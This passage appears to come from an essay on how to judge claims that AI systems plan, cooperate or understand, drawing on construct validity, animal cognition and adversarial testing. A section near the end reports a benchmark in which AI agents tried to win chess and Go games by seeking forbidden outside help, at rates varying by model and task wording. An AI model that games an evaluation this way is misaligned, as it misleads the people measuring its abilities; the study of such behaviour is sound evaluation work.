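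Schema doesn't contain the rules of any game, so the score shows that Sol could work them out when Schema made it proceed methodically. But people supplied the method, and deciding to test one's guesses before acting on them is a large part of learning an unfamiliar game. The ability therefore belongs to Sol and Schema together. GPT-6 Astra needed less help. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what it saw.

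Software built for one game may contain the knowledge that the test is meant to measure. Luo and colleagues describe a run in which four copies of Gemini 4 Argon played Minecraft from a random starting world and defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy, in about 27 hours, writing 2,783 small programs along the way. The models controlled their characters through a library of Minecraft commands instead of a keyboard and mouse. Players have also been writing guides to Minecraft for well over a decade. The run is impressive evidence that the models can organise a long project, but it shows little about how they would learn a game that nobody had explained to them.

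## Standards of evidence for claims about general capacities

Whether a victory such as the one in Minecraft is good evidence depends on which ability it is supposed to show. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. They need the concept because they cannot observe an ability directly and must infer it from what people do in a test. A record of wins at Go is an excellent measure of skill at Go but may be a poor measure of planning, just as a good spelling test can be a poor test of intelligence.

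AI researchers have begun to check their own tests for construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles presenting benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for language models. About 78 per cent of the articles defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. Only 53 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark measured the ability, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

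Even a well-made test can cover an unrepresentative part of an ability. Bean and colleagues point out that a mathematics contest without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model handles large numbers. The problem is worse for games, because their designers wanted a good contest and had no reason to make it representative of planning or cooperation.

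One way to check a test of reasoning is to see whether it ranks models more like other reasoning tests do than like tests of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons with 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same capability. One widely used test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. In some cases, benchmarks agreed mainly because they shared a format.

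These results show that a benchmark's label is poor evidence of what it measures. They don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are a single ability in language models, because companies may train their best models more thoroughly on everything, which would make separate abilities improve together. The same comparison is impossible for the famous game programs, because AlphaGo, for example, cannot take any other test of planning.

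### Name the capacity and its scope before testing

If researchers decide what a result means only after seeing it, they can count almost any success as evidence of the capacity they had in mind. People called AlphaGo creative after move 37, but nobody had said beforehand what would count as a creative move or as a lack of creativity.

The claim should also specify how well the system performs and in which situations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that language models reach "superhuman" performance on many benchmarks, and uses the word to mean better than the average person. Readers who don't know this may think the achievement is comparable to beating the best players at Go.

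The claim "this program can plan" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that the program can compare two routes on any Sokoban board of a certain size and change its choice when one of them closes. This claim is narrower, but other researchers can try to refute it.

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately. A system may, for example, predict the results of its actions well but compare those results poorly. They also suggest stating what does not count as the ability, which helps when people disagree about its definition. Someone testing cooperation could state in advance that copies of a program with the same training and nearly the same information do not show cooperation just by moving in step.

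### Choose tests on which rival explanations disagree

Researchers who study animals can't ask their subjects how they solved a problem. In *Position*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) recommend animal researchers' methods to people who test language models, starting with looking for other explanations when a subject succeeds.

The best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse who answered questions by tapping a hoof and seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognise composers. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recounts the investigation in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans could perform without his trainer, which seemed to rule out a hoax, and an official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face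 or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been stopping his taps when he saw slight changes in the questioner's expression.

Giving Hans a thousand more sums would not have shown whether he could add, because a horse that read faces instead would also have answered correctly. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations would have stayed close to 1 however many ordinary questions he answered. Pfungst needed a situation in which only one of these abilities would produce the right answer.

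Success on a task can come from a method that no person would think of using. Rane and colleagues describe a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees saw a picture and then, after a short delay, had to pick the matching one from several. They soon chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about what to choose in which case, rather than simply looking for a match as a person would.

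Controlling for one alternative explanation can introduce another. When researchers tested whether macaques could judge the number of shapes in a picture, they kept the total area of the shapes constant so that the monkeys could not just compare area. But pictures with more shapes then had smaller shapes, so the monkeys could have used size instead. The researchers eventually used seven sets of pictures, each designed to exclude a different way of succeeding without judging number.

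Rival explanations for a game program's success usually include fast reactions, better information, unprepared opponents and habits that training happened to reward, and each needs its own test. To test whether OpenAI Five plans its attacks on towers or attacks whenever its heroes are close and healthy, a researcher could set up positions in which the tower would fall but the attack would leave the program's own base open to a decisive counterattack. A program that looks ahead should hold back, while one acting on habit should attack. The positions would have to be clear enough that a good human player would hold back too.

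Animal researchers also have a rule, Morgan's canon, against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour. The rule helps guard against wishful thinking, but it is harder to apply to machines. A network that had memorised the solution to every Sokoban puzzle would be using a "lower" faculty than one that planned, but it would need far more storage, so memorisation is not automatically the more likely explanation. It seems better to work out what each explanation predicts and test those predictions.

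### Report the conditions, the aids and the interface

A score measures the performance of a whole system under particular conditions, but people often credit it to the network alone. The record of a match should give the rules and any restrictions, the amount of search, the information and reaction time of each side, any hand-written parts, and how much the opponents knew about the program. It should also include any changes the engineers made to the program between games and any games they allowed it to retry.

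The format of a test can hide an ability. Bean and colleagues found that 21 per cent of benchmarks require answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult for a model to produce. Mitchell's group gave several models puzzles that involve finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. When the models received the puzzles as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the answer wrong because they misjudged the size of the grid.

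The way a puzzle is presented can also offer a shortcut. In the text version of the same puzzles, numbers stood for colours, with 8 meaning light blue. For one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini proposed a rule based on the numerical properties of these codes. A person looking at the colours could not have thought of this rule. It fitted the examples but produced a wrong answer.

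The best way to find out how much a condition matters is to change only that condition, as the Capture the Flag researchers did when they reduced their agents' accuracy. When that is too expensive, researchers can at least describe the conditions fully so that others can judge which explanations remain open.

### Test the worst case as well as the average

Many people would trust a program that had played thousands of games without a certain kind of failure. Suppose it has played 3,000 games against ordinary opponents and has never failed. If p is its chance of failing in a single game, the 95 per cent bound is the value of p that satisfies

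(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001.

The result therefore limits the failure rate to about 0.1 per cent, but only for that sort of opponent. If the failure happens in one particular situation, its rate is a product:

p = q × f,

where q is how often the situation arises and f is how often the program fails when it does. Ordinary games put a limit on the product and may reveal almost nothing about f.

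Imagine a program that fails every time the situation arises, so that f is 1, but ordinary opponents bring the situation about in only one game in 5,000. The chance that it never arises in 3,000 games is

(1 − 1/5,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

So this program is more likely than not to finish the test with a perfect record. Researchers would need about 15,000 games to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure even once, and about 3 million if the situation arose in one game in a million. An adversary that can bring about the situation in every game would expose the failure in the first game.

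Additional ordinary games cannot replace adversarial tests. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones was rare in normal play, and only an opponent trained to exploit the weakness showed how serious it was.

How much a rare failure matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants a strong practice partner can ignore a mistake that almost never occurs in ordinary play. But the mistake matters a great deal if the claim is that the program understands a basic concept of the game, since that understanding should also hold in unusual positions. It also matters whenever an opponent can steer the game into a position where it occurs.

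If nobody finds an attack in an adversarial test, there is no simple formula for the chance that one exists, because attackers do not try situations at random. Researchers should therefore report how hard they looked, including the number of games, the computing power and how much access they had to the program.

### Vary what should not matter

A general ability should persist through changes that are irrelevant to it. Which changes are irrelevant depends on the ability. In Go, the shape of a group of stones should not affect how a player counts its liberties, and when navigating, the colour of a wall should not affect the route around it.

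Rane and colleagues cite a pigeon experiment that shows why this kind of test is necessary. The pigeons had to match pictures, and the experimenters varied only the number of pictures. The pigeons memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule with larger sets of up to 768. Either method can produce a high score on familiar pictures, so the experimenter has to include new ones to tell which method a pigeon used.

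Mitchell and Martha Lewis used the same approach to test earlier results on reasoning by analogy. In one type of puzzle, the string abc changes to abd, and the solver has to make the same change to pqrs. GPT-3 had approached or surpassed human accuracy on four sets of analogy problems. Mitchell and Lewis then rearranged some letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, so the new puzzles were not much harder in themselves, but the GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are now old, so the result is more useful as an example of method than as a guide to current systems.

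Tests of cooperation should vary the partner, among other things, and account for each player's individual skill. Ideally, the partner should also change its habits partway through a game. A program that adjusts to its partner will soon play differently, whereas one that merely happens to suit its partner will carry on as before.

### Look for the mechanism when the claim is about planning

Habit can produce the same moves as planning, so a claim about planning should rest partly on what happens inside the program. The best evidence comes from interventions like the Sokoban experiment, in which edits to the agent's plan redirected the agent more often than random edits did. Even then, the plan may not decide the final move, since Leela sometimes finds a solution and then discards it.

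Companies often keep their networks private, so outsiders can't run this kind of experiment. The nearest alternative is to tell the program about a change it has not yet experienced, such as a closed road, and see whether its first action takes the change into account. A program acting out of habit would normally have to fail a few times before it adjusted.

Researchers can also ask language models to explain their answers. In Mitchell's puzzles, models that produced the correct grid stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. The score alone would have made the models look somewhat more like people than they were. The stated rule nearly always matched the grid that the model produced, so it was probably connected to how the model reached its answer. This is weaker evidence than an intervention, because a model could work out a fitting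 explanation afterwards.

When nobody has examined the mechanism behind a behaviour, animal researchers can avoid claiming too much by describing only its function. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to their young and do so less as the young grow older. Researchers call this "functional" teaching because it helps the young learn, even if the adults have no idea what the young know. In the same way, OpenAI Five's attacks on towers could count as functional planning.

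### Measure transfer and the cost of learning

If a capacity is general, measuring it on some tasks should help predict success on others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to build measurements that do this. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

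A system's ability on a scale can be defined as the level of demand at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success, provided that the question's other demands are no higher. Unlike an ordinary score, this measure does not depend on the mix of questions. The large model Llama 3.1 answered 62 per cent of a set of science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If the set had contained many more of the hardest questions, the model's score would have fallen below 40 per cent, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

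The ratings also give a simple way to predict whether a system will succeed at a task and to explain why. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2.

To make more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model on the ratings for each of 15 language models. Given one question that the language model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictions ranked them correctly about 84 per cent of the time. The figure was 81 per cent for kinds of task left out of the training and 75 per cent for entire benchmarks left out. A rival method that learned directly from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. The scales therefore seem to capture something that carries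 over between tasks, though considerably less reliably to entirely new benchmarks.

Benchmarks used to test reasoning can differ in both the abilities they require and their difficulty. A civil service examination that its users treated as a test of logical reasoning turned out to require several other abilities. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, the same model can score above 90 per cent on one reasoning test and below 15 per cent on a harder one. Two studies can therefore seem to contradict each other about whether models reason only because their tests differed in difficulty.

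The method cannot yet settle arguments about game programs because it covers only text, and few of the questions involve acting in a changing situation. Only about 300 questions required much understanding of other minds, which matters for cooperation. But the principle would work for games. Researchers could rate many games for how far ahead a player has to look, then use a system's results on some of them to try to predict its results on the rest. If the predictions failed, the system's "planning ability" would probably be a collection of separate skills.

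Transfer tests should also record how much experience and time the learning took. Ying and colleagues propose comparing machines with people who have the same amount of both. No way of equalising these is obviously fair, so it is best to report practice, thinking time and earlier experience separately.

### Check that the win came from play

AlphaGo could only place stones, pass or resign, so its wins had to come from playing Go. A modern agent may also be able to read files and contact other programs, so it can sometimes win without playing well.

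*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often nine AI agents try to cheat when they can. In one of ten types of task, the agent had to win a game of chess or Go from a favourable position. The agent was told the game was meant to evaluate its own playing ability, but it could get outside help. The share of games in which an agent tried to cheat ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 100 per cent for Grok 4.7. These figures include failed attempts, so they do not show how many wins came from cheating.

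An agent's conduct in one task is a poor guide to its conduct in another. DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to cheat at the board games but tried to every time in several other types of task. The wording of the task also affects conduct. In a separate chess experiment, GPT-6 Astra sought forbidden help in 90 per cent of games when the instructions gave the aim as measuring its ability to beat the best chess programs, but in only 15 per cent when they referred to playing "other players" instead. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

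Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned, not that it never cheats. Researchers who report a win should therefore record everything the agent did and block outside help where they can. A win with forbidden help is not evidence that the agent can plan at chess, though it may show that the agent is resourceful.

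### What would count for and against a claim

The table applies these standards to three capacities. The strong evidence in each row would support the claim only for the game tested. Supporting a claim about a general capacity would take similar results in several games or tasks that differ from one another and from the training.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Strong evidence | What would count against it |
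|---|---|---|---|
| The system plans | It wins, its moves pay off much later, or its training gave weight to distant rewards | Editing a plan inside the network changes its actions to match, and it changes course as soon as it learns of an obstacle | It keeps to its old course after a change it can detect, or edits to its supposed plan do no more than random edits |
| The system cooperates | It wins alongside copies of itself, or partners say they like it | With varied strangers, its teams do better than the members' individual skill predicts, and it adjusts when a partner's habits change | It plays well with familiar partners but poorly with competent strangers, or ignores what its partner is doing |
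| The system understands a concept | It wins, or a probe can read the relevant facts from its activity | It judges correctly when surface details change, notices when a rule change matters, and withstands a serious search for mistakes | Opponents can exploit the same misconception again and again, in forms that a person would treat as alike |

An item in the last column counts against the claim only if the test was fair. For instance, if the system could not see the obstacle, its failure to avoid it would show little about planning.

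For the three games, one claim each comes out as follows:

- Go: "KataGo understands when a group of stones is safe." The evidence is strongly against this in the everyday sense of understanding, because KataGo kept losing rings to new attacks even after training on earlier ones.
- Dota 2: "OpenAI Five makes long-term plans." This remains open, since its play and its internal activity fit both planning and habit, and OpenAI reported no experiment that could separate them.
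- Quake III: "The Capture the Flag agents can cooperate with strangers." There is some support for this within the game, but the agents' individual skill could explain much of it.

### Are the standards stricter than those for people?

We don't need to alter a person's brain to accept that they planned a holiday, so it may seem unfair to require evidence from similar interventions on a machine.

Requiring more evidence for a Go program than for a person is mostly justified, because we already know much more about people. Someone who plans a holiday has a brain like everyone else's and has probably planned meals, journeys and work before, so we rarely need a special test. A Go program has no such history outside Go, so we need a test to get that evidence.

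Researchers treat human subjects in much the same way when less is known about them. Mitchell describes a long dispute about whether babies prefer helpful characters. In 2007, researchers showed babies a puppet struggling to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The babies nearly always reached for the helper. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced after being helped to the top. When they varied the bouncing, the babies' choices followed the bouncing and not the helping. The first group's lead author replied in 2015 that changes to the scene might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Even with human subjects, researchers looked for rival explanations and were still repeating the experiment 17 years later.

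The objection is stronger when it concerns the level of performance. If understanding required a perfect record against every possible adversary, no person would understand anything. Magicians reliably fool intelligent adults who know that coins do not vanish. In Mitchell's experiment, people also gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about a tenth of the puzzles they solved. The standard for a machine should therefore come from people who take the same test under conditions as similar as possible. Asking for more evidence about a machine is reasonable, but requiring it to make fewer mistakes than a competent person is not.

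### Could failure show a different competence?

A system that fails a test may have the capacity but be unable to show it, as Firestone pointed out, or it may have a different ability that is valuable in its own right. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives an example of the first. In early studies, dogs often could not find a reward that an experimenter had hidden in a container and then moved to a new place. They seemed not to understand that objects still exist when out of sight. Later research showed that the container distracted them, and tests using other measures suggest that they do understand this.

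Language models have had similar trouble with arithmetic. They receive text in chunks, and a chunk may be a whole number or an awkward part of a longer one. Voudouris and colleagues report that models did much better at sums with large numbers when researchers reduced this problem, so the earlier failures came partly from how the numbers were split.

Clever Hans is an example of the second kind. He could not do arithmetic, but he could read Pfungst's face even when Pfungst tried to control his expression. The chimpanzees with their 17 rules had also found a real solution to the task. Neither case shows that the animals had no ability.

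But a different ability works in different situations, and anyone who wants to rely on it needs to know which ones. Hans could answer questions on any subject, but only if the questioner knew the answer. So the objection changes what researchers should conclude from a failure, but the original claim still fails. Researchers still have to say what the other ability is and test it. For example, OpenAI Five's copies may have been extremely good at coordinating with players who shared their information and training. Researchers could measure how far that ability extends by gradually increasing the differences in what each copy knows and recording when their teamwork begins to suffer.
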